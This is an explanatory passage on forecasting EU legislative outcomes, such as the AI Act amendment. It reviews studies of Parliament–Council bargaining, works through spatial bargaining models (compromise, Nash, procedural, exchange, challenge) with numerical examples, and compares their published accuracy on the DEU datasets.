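In the standard reading of this formula, αi adjusts for document length and ψj for how common the word is. The weight βj measures how strongly the word separates one position from another, and ωi is the document's place on the line. If one side writes "binding" where the other writes "voluntary", those words get large weights, and how often the joint text uses each one moves its estimated position towards one side. Franchino and Mariotto counted a file as a success for Parliament if the joint text was closer to Parliament's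 second reading than to the Council's position.

The outcome was closer to Parliament's position on 54 of the 179 files and closer to the Council's on the rest, almost 70%. Franchino and Mariotto explain this by who sits on the committee. Every government has a seat in the Council's delegation and can hold out for what it wants. Parliament sends a delegation whose agreement the full chamber can only accept or reject, so the delegates have room to make concessions and the Council can press for them. Parliament's plenary is in a similar position when it votes on a trilogue deal.

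Parliament's average success over all 179 files probably understates how well it would do under today's rules. Its chance of success was about 25 percentage points lower when the Council had to decide unanimously, but the AI Act and its amendment needed only a qualified majority of governments. Its chance was 15 to 18 points higher after the Treaty of Amsterdam took effect in 1999 and ended the Council's power to make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. It was also 13 to 15 points higher when Parliament's rapporteur came from one of the two largest political groups.

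König, Lindberg and colleagues (2007), in *Bicameral Conflict Resolution in the European Union*, found the opposite. They interviewed Parliament's rapporteurs about 73 conflicts that went to conciliation between May 1999 and July 2002. The rapporteurs placed Parliament, the Council and the outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. Parliament was closer to the outcome in 56% of the conflicts, the Council was closer in 26%, and the two were equally close in 18%.

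Rapporteurs may exaggerate their own success. König and colleagues compared some of the placements with those in the dataset behind *The European Union Decides*, whose experts came mainly from Council institutions. Of the 31 placements that could be compared, 28 differed by no more than 25 points, a generous margin that covers a quarter of the scale. Where the differences were larger, the rapporteurs did not always report the better result for Parliament. On one clause in an education programme, the rapporteur described an even compromise where the other dataset recorded a complete win for Parliament.

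Franchino and Mariotto also object to the finding that an institution does better when it is closer to the existing law. In 42 of the 73 conflicts, König and colleagues had no information about the existing law, so they coded Parliament and the Council as equally close to it. The objection weakens that explanation of success but does not affect the count of wins.

Different periods cannot fully explain the disagreement. In the parliamentary term from 1999 to 2004, which includes all of König and colleagues' cases, Franchino and Mariotto found joint texts closer to Parliament on 33 of 86 files, or 38%. That was Parliament's best term, but still well below 56%. The two selections of files overlap heavily, so much of the difference is probably because one study compares entire documents and the other compares the main point of conflict.

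A directive on ozone pollution that König and colleagues describe shows how judgments about who won can differ. Parliament wanted to allow ozone levels to exceed the target on no more than 20 days a year, as the Commission had proposed, and the Council wanted 25. The joint text allowed 25 days, but Parliament kept the strict target value and the duty to reach it by 2010, and secured a compliance review in 2020 with a public report. Someone who cared most about the number of days would call this a win for the Council, though a rapporteur could fairly remember it as a win for Parliament. A count of changed words might support either view, depending on the length of the reporting clauses.

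König and colleagues found that the Council did better when a dispute had several dimensions, although the evidence was weak (significant only at the 10% level). This may partly reconcile the two studies, since a program that analyzes the whole text covers every dimension. It is also a reason for caution about AI laws, which combine many disputes in one file.

### What trilogues changed for Parliament

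Some of the findings that favour Parliament compare its success in informal negotiation with its success under the formal procedure, not with the Council's. Even if Parliament gains from trilogues, the final text could still be further from Parliament's text than from the Council's.

Häge and Kaeding (2007), in *Reconsidering the European Parliament's Legislative Influence*, argued that the Council is keener than Parliament to avoid conciliation because its ambassadors have too little time for it, so it makes concessions to get an early deal. They compared two transport directives that the Commission proposed on the same day in 2003. Parliament got 33% of its amendments fully or largely adopted in the directive on driving licences, which was agreed informally, and 24% in the one on enforcing driving-time limits, which was agreed only in conciliation.

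That difference depends on whether partly adopted amendments count as successes, as Häge and Kaeding acknowledge. Negotiators rejected 54% of Parliament's amendments outright on each directive, and if partly adopted amendments count, Parliament did slightly better in conciliation, with 46% against 44%. With only two laws, this is weak evidence that Parliament wins individual amendments more completely in early deals. Laloux's summary of the later literature still finds that trilogues strengthened Parliament against the Council in most studies, though not in all.

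*Trilogues in EU Legislation* (Pierce, 2023) also shows that the answer can depend on the measure. It found no difference in the number of changes, measured with DocuToads, between files that went through trilogues and files that did not. However, the trilogue files shifted less in ideological position, as measured with Wordfish. Negotiators can rewrite much of a proposal without moving its politics very far, so a forecaster cannot tell from the amount of rewriting alone how much the policy has changed.

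The studies support leaning modestly towards the Council's text where the mandates conflict. The deviation scores and the larger of the two conciliation studies both point that way. Egendal, who reviewed 100 articles on trilogues, concludes that compromises are on average closer to the Council's preferred outcome than to Parliament's. But the 70% from conciliation should not serve as the probability that the Council wins a particular point, because it describes whole documents under a procedure that no act has gone through since 2013. Individual points can also go Parliament's way, as with the marking deadline in the AI amendment, which ended closer to Parliament's date than to the Council's.

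### What a word count cannot tell a forecaster

All of these text measures give every word the same weight. Egendal notes that the 4% of words that come from trilogues may be the most important or most controversial in the law. A forecast that copied the Commission's sentence on the marking deadline would score very well on word share, even though it had the wrong date.

A word share also combines text that nobody questioned with text that survived opposition. Much of the 63% from the Commission consists of definitions, cross-references and standard clauses on committees and entry into force, which negotiators copy from one column to the next without discussion. A forecaster therefore cannot use the figure to estimate how often the Commission's wording survives once Parliament or the Council has challenged it, which is the rate that matters for a disputed provision.

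The origin study and the deviation index also treat recitals like articles. Negotiators can offer a recital in place of a binding rule, although recitals still matter because courts use them to interpret a law and negotiators argue over them. Häge and Kaeding expected recitals to make up more of Parliament's successes where talks were harder, and the two transport directives fit this pattern. Recitals made up two of the six amendments that negotiators fully adopted on driving time, where the talks were harder, and one of the 22 on driving licences. These numbers are tiny, but a forecaster who counts recitals and articles together would miss such a trade.

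The length of a mandate can distort the scores too. If Parliament adds long passages it expects to give away, deleting them produces a high deviation score although Parliament has lost little it cared about. Laloux and Delreux used the earliest mandates they could find, hoping to capture sincere instructions, since later ones might already reflect the talks. But an early mandate can still contain demands its drafters included to trade away.

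A forecaster can reduce some of these problems by comparing texts row by row in the four-column document. Rows where all three opening texts agree can go into the forecast unchanged, and rows where both mandates make the same change can take the new wording. A program that compares the remaining rows should keep "not", "may", "shall" and all numbers, since these often decide what a rule requires. The forecaster should count recitals separately. The program can list the rows where the mandates differ, but a person, or a language model whose coding a person checks, has to decide what each difference means in law.

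That leaves a much shorter list of real disputes, and the number of changed words does not predict how they will be resolved. For that, a forecaster needs the positions and salience that bargaining models use.

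## How spatial bargaining models turn positions into a forecast

A spatial bargaining model can predict the outcome of each dispute that remains after the texts are compared, using the actors' positions. The model represents the dispute as a line, places each actor at the outcome it favours most, and assumes that an actor is less satisfied the further the result lies from that point. Achen (2006), in *Institutional realism and bargaining models*, describes political decisions as a two-stage process in which actors bargain under few rules and formal voting then settles any remaining differences. Bargaining models focus on the first stage and treat votes mainly as a source of bargaining weight, while procedural models derive the outcome from who may propose, amend and block a text.

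### From a dispute to an issue scale

The best-known scales come from the dataset behind *The European Union Decides*. *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, by Schneider, Finke and Bailer, describes how the interviewers built them. An expert on each proposal named the points in dispute, put the two most extreme actors at 0 and 100, and placed the others between them. The expert also placed the final outcome and the reversion point (what applies if the talks fail) on the scale.

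The actors' positions set the ends of each issue's scale, so 50 points can mean six weeks on one issue and the difference between a ban and a warning label on another. Only 20 of the 162 issues in the dataset had a natural unit, such as an amount of money. On 109 issues, the experts could rank the options but had to judge the distances between them. If the options are no reporting duty, reports on request and yearly reports, the order is clear, but the drafts don't show whether reports on request belong at 50 or at 30. On the other 33 issues, all actors stood at one end or the other. A forecast of 46 on such an issue may not match any possible rule, and shows little more than that the two sides are evenly matched.

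The scores are also coarse. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, points out that 75% of the recorded outcomes are multiples of ten, which suggests that the experts did not measure finely. A forecaster should therefore not read much into a gap of three or four points between two models.

The date of a position also matters. The experts gave positions as they stood shortly before the Council settled its own. Arregui Moreno (2006), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Mechanisms in the EU Decision Making Process*, quotes a negotiator on the EU's chocolate directive saying that positions "tend to be more extreme" at the start and converge as people learn what is feasible. An average of positions hardly changes if both sides exaggerate equally, but it moves towards one side if only that side exaggerates. A forecaster working from early comments should therefore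 look for demands that an actor has already softened elsewhere.

Some actors take no visible position. Schneider and colleagues placed them halfway between the reversion point and the Commission's proposal, reasoning that they did not care which prevailed. Actors may stay silent for other reasons, so it is worth running a model with and without them.

The reversion point can lie outside the range of positions. On the marking deadline in the AI amendment, if Parliament's date is at 0 and the Council's is at 100, the existing law's date of 2 August 2026 is at −100. Some issues have no reversion point because the EU has no earlier policy on them. Bueno de Mesquita counts 37 such issues among the 162.

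### Averaging the positions

Four invented actors are enough to show how the models work. Power here means votes, and salience is how much an actor cares about the issue, from 0 (not at all) to 1.

| Actor | Position | Power | Salience | Power × salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 70 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The compromise model is a weighted average:

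y = Σ(vi × si × xi) / Σ(vi × si)

Here y is the predicted outcome, and xi, vi and si are the position, power and salience of actor i. The top of the fraction is 0 + 60 + 140 + 100 = 300 and the bottom is 6.5, so the forecast is about 46. The forecast also minimises the weighted sum of squared distances from the actors' positions. Every actor pulls the result towards its own position, including those that the others could outvote.

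The unweighted mean, which leaves out power and salience, is 50. The two weights almost cancel in this example because A has the most votes but cares least.

The weighted median is the position at which the running total of weights, counted from one end, reaches half of the whole. The total here is 6.5, so half is 3.25. A alone has 1.5, and A and B together have 3.5, so the median is B's position, 30. A majority of the weight would oppose a move in either direction from there. Unlike an average, the median can jump from one position to another when the weights change. If A's salience were 0.3 instead of 0.5, A and B together would hold just under half the weight and the median would be 70, while the compromise forecast would only rise from 46 to 51.

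The minimax solution is the outcome y that minimises the largest loss to any single actor, where an actor's loss is si × (xi − y)². In the example, only A and D affect the result, because the actors at the ends have the most to lose. Their losses are equal when y is about 59, which is closer to D's position because A cares less. The calculation leaves out power and is based on fairness, so the model suits talks in which everyone feels obliged to keep the unhappiest party in the agreement.

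The weights in the compromise model are estimates. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2009), in *Compromise, exchange and challenge in the European Union*, hold that formal rules matter because they determine who takes part and how much weight each actor has. Researchers often calculate that weight with the Shapley-Shubik index, which considers every possible order in which governments could join a coalition one at a time. A government's index is the share of those orders in which its votes bring the coalition up to the required majority. If a text needs five of the eight votes in the example, the shares are 42% for A, 25% each for B and C, and 8% for D. If it needs all eight, the last government to join always completes the majority, so each has 25%.

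These numbers change the forecast considerably. The compromise model gives 42 with the index for a five-vote majority in place of raw votes, and 57 with equal power. The original comparison used equal power where the Council had to be unanimous and the index elsewhere. Bueno de Mesquita thinks equal power suits the EU in general, because its members respect one another's views whatever the voting rule.

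Researchers disagree even about whether salience strengthens or weakens an actor. In the compromise model, an actor that cares more about an issue gets more of what it wants. Schneider and colleagues cite an old argument in bargaining theory for the opposite view, that a party eager for a deal concedes more to get one, and they interpret their own results as support for it. A crude way to model this view is to divide power by salience instead of multiplying the two. The forecast in the example would then fall from 46 to 27, because A's lack of interest would strengthen it.

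Both arguments can be right, because they concern different things. A government may care a lot about the content of a rule, which is a reason to hold out, or about having some rule soon, which is a reason to give in. A single salience score can mix the two. Arregui and Perarnaud, who got their scores by interviewing policy experts for a later version of the dataset, warn that the scores can have more than one meaning. The newer of two models that Bueno de Mesquita compares has a separate score for resolve, which measures how far an actor would rather hold firm than reach an agreement. Anyone collecting this information for an AI law should ask separately how much each actor cares about the rule's content and how much it cares about having a rule soon.

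### The Nash solution and the cost of failure

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers settle on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement. In the form used for EU laws, it is the y that maximises

Π [ui(y) − ui(q)]^vi

where q is the reversion point and ui is actor i's utility, usually the negative of si × (xi − y)². The symbol Π means that the gains of all actors are multiplied together. Because one zero makes the whole product zero, the solution gives everybody something. Power enters as an exponent, since multiplying one actor's gain by a constant would raise every product equally and leave the best y where it was.

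If the reversion point in the example is 0, A already has exactly what it wants and loses from any change. The Nash solution must leave all four actors at least as well off as the reversion point, so it is also 0. A's weak interest in the issue and the five votes on the other side don't change this result.

That result depends on A losing nothing when the talks fail. An EU law usually passes or fails as a whole, though, and a government content with the existing rule on one point may badly need the rest of the package. The 2026 talks on the AI Act were like this, because the high-risk requirements would have started in August without a deal. One way to represent this is to add a fixed cost of failure, F, to every actor's gain from agreement. The gain becomes

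F + si × (xi − q)² − si × (xi − y)²

To give a sense of scale, F = 10,000 is the loss that an actor with full salience suffers when the outcome lies 100 points away. With the reversion point still at 0, the example gives these solutions:

| Cost of failure, F | Nash solution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 39 |
| 100,000 | 45 |
| No limit | 46 |

The last value is the compromise forecast, and a result by Achen explains why. *Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, 2006) summarises Achen as showing that the average of positions weighted by power and salience approximates the Nash solution when actors' losses grow with the square of distance. The approximation is good when failure would be very bad for the actors. Taking the logarithm of the product turns it into a sum without changing which y maximises it. When F is much larger than the other terms, the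 logarithm of each gain is approximately log F plus the other terms divided by F. Neither log F nor the term with q depends on y, so neither affects the choice of y. What remains is −Σ vi × si × (xi − y)² / F, which is largest when y is the weighted average.

The result gives the compromise model a basis in bargaining theory, but only when everyone in the talks prefers most possible compromises to failure. If a government would be happy to see the entire law fail, averaging its position with the others overstates how far it will compromise.

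Schneider and colleagues avoided the reversion point in another way in their test of Nash models. Their benchmark for each actor is the utility it could expect if luck decided the outcome and every actor were equally likely to be lucky. If this means a lottery in which each of the four positions in the example is equally likely to win, and the actors have equal power and salience, the Nash solution is 50. A no longer compares offers with its own ideal outcome, so it has a reason to accept a compromise.

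When negotiators lose little by failing to agree, the result should be closer to the existing law, which is the reversion point. Napel and Widgrén (2003), in *Bargaining and Distribution of Power in the EU's Conciliation Committee*, found that the Nash solution favours whichever of Parliament and the Council is closer to the existing law. If each side's losses grow in proportion to the result's distance from its ideal point, the solution is the closer side's ideal point. For the marking deadline, this gives a forecast of 0, Parliament's date. If losses grow with the square of that distance and the two institutions have equal power, the forecast is 22. The negotiators' date was 33, which is 33 points from the first forecast, 11 from the second and 17 from a plain mean of 50. One date cannot validate a model, but this one shows that the reversion point can contain information that the compromise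 model discards.

### Models built on voting rules

A procedural model works like a game with fixed moves. Junge and König (2007) describe its logic in *What's Wrong with EU Spatial Analysis?* The forecaster first finds the pivotal state, which is the government closest to the existing law whose vote is needed to pass the new law. If that government's ideal point is x, it accepts any text at least as close to x as the reversion point q is, so its acceptable range runs from q to 2x − q. The forecaster then removes any texts that the other players could successfully amend. The remaining texts are the adoptable policies, and the model's forecast is the one the proposer likes best.

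In the example, A is pivotal under unanimity and accepts only 0, so the forecast is 0. The Nash solution is also 0 if it includes no loss from failing to agree, because A can refuse any change in both cases. The compromise model gives 46 because A has only a share of the weight and no veto.

This forecast is very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the existing law were slightly worse for A, at −20, A would accept anything up to 20, and a Commission that wanted the highest possible value would propose 20. Because the end of the range is 2x − q, an error of five points in the pivotal state's position moves the forecast by ten, while the same error in A's position moves the compromise forecast by about one.

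Now suppose that five of the eight votes are enough, the reversion point is back at 0, and the model also includes a Parliament and a Commission that both want 100. B becomes pivotal, because C and D have only three votes between them, and B accepts anything from 0 to 60. A text below 30 would not last, since B, C, D and Parliament would all prefer to amend it upwards. Parliament would refuse to lower a text between 30 and 60, and B would refuse to raise it. The adoptable policies therefore run from 30 to 60. The forecast is 60 if the Commission proposes, and 30 if the Council presidency leads and shares B's position.

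Scholars disagree about who acts as the proposer under the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission writes the first draft, but Parliament and the Council can rewrite it between them in conciliation. Junge and König simulated 1,000 random disputes and compared the forecasts with the Commission, Parliament or the Council as proposer. The choice of proposer made only a moderate difference. The number of issues in the model and their salience to the actors mattered more, so a forecaster should spend more effort on finding out what the actors want than on deciding who the proposer is.

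The voting threshold is different because it determines who can block. If the text in the example needed six votes instead of five, A would be pivotal again and the forecast would fall from 60 to 0. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén doubt that EU governments use the rules this ruthlessly. Officials in Brussels regard consensus as the right way to decide, and coalitions change so much between proposals that a government outvoted today may be a necessary ally next month. The three researchers think procedural models probably forecast less well than averaging because they treat every law as a single encounter.

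### Trades and threats

The compromise model leaves the actors where they started and averages them. Two other models let them move.

In the position exchange model, which Stokman and Van Oosten published in 1994, two actors trade positions on two issues. According to Arregui Moreno, the partners must be on opposite sides of the compromise forecast on both issues and differ in which issue they care about more. Each then shifts its position on the issue it cares about less, and the deal is binding.

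Suppose the four actors also dispute a second issue, on which A is at 100 with salience 1 and D is at 0 with salience 0.5. B and C have the same weights as before. A agrees to move from 0 to 40 on the first issue, which raises the compromise forecast there by 9 points. In return, D moves from 0 to 100 on the second issue, which raises the forecast there by 7. Weighted by each actor's salience, A gains 6.7 and gives up 4.6, while D gains 9.2 and gives up 3.3, so both are better off. B was not consulted, and the forecast on the first issue moves from 46 to 55, further from B's position of 30.

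Trades that harm third parties can make agreement harder, because those parties may object. Schneider and colleagues report that, across the 66 proposals in the original dataset, the exchanges the model generated did about twice as much harm as good to third parties. Anyone forecasting a package deal should therefore consider whom it harms, as well as whether the two partners gain.

Bueno de Mesquita's challenge model replaces trades with pressure. Each actor considers whether to challenge the position of each of the others. Arregui Moreno writes the expected value of a challenge in a form equivalent to

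sj × [P × G + (1 − P) × L] + (1 − sj) × G

Here sj is the target's salience, which the model also uses as the probability that the target resists. P is the challenger's chance of winning if the target resists, G is the challenger's gain when the target moves, and L is its loss when the challenger has to move instead. Suppose G is 10, L is −10 and P is 0.4. The expected value of challenging a target with salience 1 is −2. For A, with salience 0.5, it is 4, because A has a 50% chance of giving in. The challenger subtracts what it expects to get by leaving the target alone and proceeds if the result is positive.

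An actor that receives several challenges responds to the one that requires the smallest move from its original position. The process then repeats from the new positions, usually for about three rounds, and the forecast is the final weighted median. The moves are not binding, so an actor can drift back towards its old position. In the example, the median starts at 30 and would jump to 70 if C won B over.

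In Bueno de Mesquita's newer, more elaborate model, each pair of actors plays a game in which either side can make an offer, compromise, coerce or back down, without knowing how tough the other is. Each pair plays twice per round, once in each direction, so four actors play twelve games. The model requires the resolve score as well as position, influence and salience. He expects both of his models to do less well where the same people meet repeatedly and trade favours, as he says they do in the EU.

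### What drafts can supply

The models ask for different inputs, and the public record of an EU law covers some much better than others.

| Input | What the documents show | What needs interviews or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | Rows on which the mandates differ | Which rows belong to the same dispute |
| Positions of the institutions | Proposal and mandates | Which demands are there to be traded away |
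| Positions of governments and political groups | Written comments, amendments, public debates | Positions of those who stay silent |
| Power | Voting rules and thresholds | Which power measure fits the talks |
| Reversion point | The existing law | How costly failure would be for each actor |
| Salience | Weak hints | Nearly all of it |

Governments' positions are harder to find than those of the institutions, but the Council's televised meetings can supplement the written comments. Bicchi and Arregui describe a project that transcribed finance ministers' public debates and coded them by hand, with results that generally matched the interview data. Ministers may hide their real aims on camera, though, and much of the bargaining happens elsewhere. Language models can now rank statements along a policy scale with less work than hand coding, but they can only code positions that appear in a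 document.

Amendments provide a long written record of what each political group in Parliament wants. *DEU IV* (Bicchi and Arregui 2026) uses amendments, other documents and interviews with 119 experts to place the political groups, the Commission and the Council on 113 issues from the 2019–2024 term. It is the closest match in time to the AI Act talks, and it covers the groups separately, whereas earlier versions treated Parliament as one actor.

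Salience remains the main gap, though documents can provide a first guess. According to Degner and Leuffen (2016), researchers studying the eurozone reforms coded both salience and positions from documents before their interviews. A government that submits its own wording on an article, and returns to the point in later comments, probably cares more than one that supports somebody else's text. A forecaster might give the first government a salience weight of 1.25 and the others a weight of 1. A larger difference would rely too heavily on the documents, which also reflect how many staff a government has.

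A forecaster with no information on salience would set every value to 1. The compromise forecast for the four actors would then be 37.5 instead of 46, because A would count fully. Halving A's salience raises the forecast by six points, while halving any other actor's salience moves it by less than five. A forecaster who could arrange only one interview should therefore use it to find out how much A cares about the issue.

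## How accurate the bargaining models have been

Researchers usually score these models by their mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome in points on the issue scale:

MAE = Σ |forecast − outcome| / n

Here n is the number of issues, and the vertical bars mean that a forecast 20 points too high counts the same as one 20 points too low. A model that missed by 5, 10 and 45 points on three issues would have a mean absolute error of 20.

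A useful benchmark is a forecaster who knows nothing about a dispute and always answers 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. If outcomes were spread evenly over the scale, this forecaster would miss by 25 points on average. If one side won every dispute outright, all outcomes would be 0 or 100 and the average miss would be 50. *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms* (Franchino and Mariotto, 2022) gives some evidence of where real disputes fall. It examines 35 disputed issues in the EU's reforms of its economic rules between 1997 and 2013. The minimax solution, which minimises the largest loss to any actor, almost always gave a forecast close to 50 and missed by 31 points on average, so always guessing 50 would have done about as well.

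### The shared datasets

Most tests use the "Decision-making in the European Union" (DEU) datasets. The first version, used in *The European Union Decides*, covers 162 disputed issues from 66 proposals, all from when the EU had 15 members. Researchers later extended it to 331 issues in 125 proposals, about half from after the 2004 enlargement. The third version, which Arregui and Perarnaud describe in *A new dataset on legislative decision-making in the European Union*, has 363 issues in 141 proposals. Most published comparisons of models use the first version.

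The first dataset includes only proposals on which the EU reached a final decision, so withdrawn and stalled proposals are missing. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén acknowledge that this may have affected their main finding, that the EU decides by consensus. For an AI law, the published errors therefore indicate only how far off a model's forecast would be if the law passes.

### The contest on 162 issues

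Bueno de Mesquita tested his two models against simple averages on all 162 issues. He took the result for the best Nash model from the study by Schneider and colleagues, who did not report a median error. All the other figures below are calculated as if the actors were equally powerful.

| Model | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution with salience | 19.5 | not reported |
| Average weighted by salience | 22.5 | 14.4 |
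| Bueno de Mesquita's new model | 22.8 | 12.7 |
| Weighted median | 28.2 | 20.0 |
| Bueno de Mesquita's old model | 30.2 | 20.5 |

The median errors are much lower than the mean errors because most forecasts were fairly close and a minority were very far off. For example, errors of 5, 8, 14, 20 and 65 points have a median of 14 and a mean of 22, similar to the figures for the weighted average in the table. Many of the large errors probably come from disputes that one side won outright, since an average falls somewhere between the sides' positions.

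The weighted median is always a position that some actor holds, so it is often exactly right but sometimes wrong by the whole scale. On 40 issues where governments had to be unanimous and Parliament only gave an opinion, it had a median error of 2.5 points and a mean error of 25, compared with 6.2 and 16.3 for the weighted average. The weighted median may suit someone who needs the exact rule, but the weighted average is better for avoiding large errors.

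The new model and the weighted average are almost equally accurate. The Nash model's lead of three points is larger, but still too small to mean much on such coarse scales. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, points out that Schneider and colleagues filled in missing positions with estimates, calls this highly problematic, and suspects that Bueno de Mesquita did the same. Schneider and colleagues also did not test their models against the compromise model.

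Achen's *Evaluating political decision-making models*, a chapter of *The European Union Decides*, reports the original comparison of the models. The version of the compromise model that includes formal voting power among its weights did best among the models built on theory, but the plain mean of the positions did just as well. Golub therefore considers that version a failure, because a theory should beat a baseline that uses no theory. The tie is useful to forecasters because positions are the easiest input to get from documents, and the test suggests that leaving out the other inputs loses little accuracy.

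Among the other models in the original contest, bargaining models beat procedural ones, and models that mixed the two did worse the more procedure they included. Bueno de Mesquita's older model, the challenge model, did only slightly better than the procedural models, although it had matched or beaten the compromise model in a smaller trial published in 1994. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén attribute that earlier success to chance.

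Because Bueno de Mesquita did not expect his models to suit the EU's routine bargaining, he looked separately at the 37 issues without a reversion point, where he expected tougher talks. The new model's mean error on these was 16.9, against 19.4 for the weighted average. On the 111 issues from new laws rather than amendments, the mean errors were almost equal, at 23.4 for the new model and 23.8 for the weighted average. He also ran a stepwise regression, which selects the forecasts that best explain the outcomes. It selected the new model on both subsets and the weighted average on the full set. This partly supports his argument, but the two models' forecasts are so similar that small differences can decide which one the regression selects.

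His strongest result comes from nine other issues for which experts had also estimated each actor's resolve, an extra score that the new model requires. The new model's average error was 8.9 points, against 11.8 for the weighted average and 21.5 for the old model. When he set every actor's resolve to 50, the new model's error rose to about 22. The 1994 trial is a reminder that nine issues are very few. If the result holds up, the new model's advantage comes from the resolve scores, which drafts do not contain, and without them the weighted average was far more accurate.

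### Voting power and the procedure used for AI laws

The AI Act and its amendment went through the ordinary legislative procedure, formerly called codecision, with qualified majority voting in the Council. The compromise model did worst on this combination of procedure and voting rule in Golub's figures. The table also includes the older consultation procedure, under which Parliament could only give an opinion.

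| Procedure and Council voting rule | Issues | Error with formal voting power | Error with power in experts' range | Error with best-fitting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codecision, qualified majority | 56 | 27.3 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| Codecision, unanimity | 12 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 6.1 |
| Consultation, qualified majority | 55 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 20.5 |
| Consultation, unanimity | 39 | 17.3 | 15.3 | 10.8 |

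Golub wanted to know how much of the error comes from using the wrong power scores. Trying every combination of scores for 17 actors would take a supercomputer about 100,000 years, so he used an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 100 sets of scores, drops the sets that predict worst, recombines the better ones with a few random changes, and repeats until the forecasts stop improving. He ran one version in which each score could take any value from 0 to 100, and another in which it had to stay within the range that experts had given for each actor's power.

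The best-fitting power scores are hard to believe. For codecision with a qualified majority, they give France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom no power and make Sweden and Ireland the strongest actors. The algorithm fitted the scores to known outcomes, which makes them unsuitable for forecasting a new law. They are more useful as a limit on the accuracy that better power scores could achieve. Across all 162 issues, even the best-fitting scores leave an average error of about 17 points, which must come from the positions, the salience scores or the model itself.

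Giving every actor equal power is a simpler change that needs no hindsight. On the same 56 issues under codecision with a qualified majority, it lowered the error of Bueno de Mesquita's weighted average to 23.8, from 28.5 with formal voting power. Equal power is therefore a sensible starting point for forecasting an AI law, although Franchino and Mariotto got their best results with voting weights.

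### The contest on economic governance

Franchino and Mariotto placed the existing law at 0 on every issue and the most ambitious reform at 100. They relied mainly on documents, and gave an actor slightly more salience on issues where it had made a special effort to put its view on record.

| Model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Compromise model | 18.5 |
| Procedural model, costly failure | 20.0 |
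| Plain mean | 20.3 |
| Nash solution, costly failure | 20.7 |
| Minimax solution | 30.7 |
| Procedural model with reversion point | 31.4 |
| Nash solution with reversion point | 47.9 |

The reversion point greatly affects these forecasts. The Nash solution with a reversion point predicted 31 on average, while outcomes averaged 59, and a constant guess of 50 would have been much more accurate. A single government content with the existing law can keep this forecast near 0, but such governments accepted reform because failing to agree would have been harmful. Failure in 1997 would probably have kept some countries out of the euro, and failure during the debt crisis would have delayed bailouts.

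The procedural model with costly failure leaves out the existing law on the single issue. It predicts the Commission's preferred option among those that the voting rules protect from amendment. It came closer to the outcome than the compromise model on 18 issues, tied on six and was further away on 11. The compromise model still had the lower mean error because the procedural model's misses were larger. Schneider and colleagues similarly found that Nash models that include power resources were less accurate on average than other Nash models but relatively good at predicting the exact outcome.

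In Finke and Bailer's study of the later reforms in the same field, by contrast, the best forecasts came from a procedural model that includes the existing law. Franchino and Mariotto suggest that the coding explains the difference. Finke and Bailer identified about a third as many disputes and merged them into three broad dimensions, and the existing law may matter more at that level than for a single provision. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it by coding the same files both ways.

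Failure to pass the 2026 amendment of the AI Act would also have had serious consequences. For a law like this, a forecaster should start with a model that leaves out the reversion point on each issue, and add it only for issues over which an actor could credibly let the whole law fail.

### The dispute over measurement error

The DEU data give no margin of error for actors' positions. Slapin (2014), in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, argues that this undermines comparisons between models, because errors in the positions reduce the accuracy of some models more than others.

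Slapin used invented data to test whether a regression would favour the procedural model, which generated the outcomes, or the Nash solution. In the procedural model, one actor proposes a text on each of 150 issues and the other accepts or rejects it, with the existing law at 0. He computed the true outcomes from this model, then added random errors to every position and outcome. When the errors had a standard deviation of 4 points, the regression favoured the procedural model in 77% of 1,000 runs. At 8 points, it did so in fewer than 2%.

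The procedural forecast can double a mistake in the second actor's position, while the Nash solution depends on both actors' positions, and mistakes in them partly cancel. Slapin thinks one should expect an error of at least about 8 points in the DEU data.

In a second simulation, Slapin gave Parliament and a Council of seven governments equal power and again added errors of 8 points. In 92% of runs, the regression estimated that the Council was stronger, because averaging seven governments' positions removes much of the error, while Parliament has only one recorded position. When he applied a statistical correction to the real data from 125 proposals, the estimated influence of Parliament and the Commission roughly doubled. Weights for Parliament taken from older studies may therefore be too low.

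Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014), in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, agree that measurement error matters but reject Slapin's conclusion. They argue that his result depends on an unrealistic assumption about how preferences are distributed among EU decision makers. They ran simulations with distributions closer to the existing evidence and found that if the EU worked as the procedural model describes, that model would have predicted more accurately than its rivals, even with large errors in the data. They still advise against discarding procedural models.

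Franchino and Mariotto's noise tests, which use real positions, partly support Slapin. When they randomly moved some positions to other categories, the errors of the procedural models changed by 5.5 points on average and those of the bargaining models by 1.1. When they added growing amounts of random noise, the procedural model with costly failure fell from second best to third worst. They also assumed in turn that each of the two leading models was exactly right, then scrambled the positions. The compromise model missed by 3.3 points and the procedural model by 10.3, so a researcher comparing them would have wrongly concluded that the procedural model was worse.

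The same figures show that the simulated coding mistakes account for only part of the models' error. The compromise model actually missed by 18.5 points and the procedural model by 20, far more than scrambled positions alone would produce. Either the real coding mistakes are larger than the simulated ones, or both models leave out something important about how the EU bargains.

Drafts help with part of this, because Parliament's and the Commission's positions are available in writing. Franchino and Mariotto got smaller errors when they left these two positions unchanged. Governments' positions are less certain, and under qualified majority voting the procedural forecast can depend on a single government's position. A forecaster who has good evidence about the governments that could block the text can try a procedural model, but otherwise an average is safer.

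### The claim of 90 per cent accuracy

Bueno de Mesquita's old model has a much better reputation outside the EU. He writes that independent auditors found it accurate about 90% of the time in more than 1,700 cases, and cites Stanley Feder's evaluations of its use at the CIA. He adds that the figure's meaning is less clear than he would like, because most of the assessments include no explanation of how accuracy was measured.

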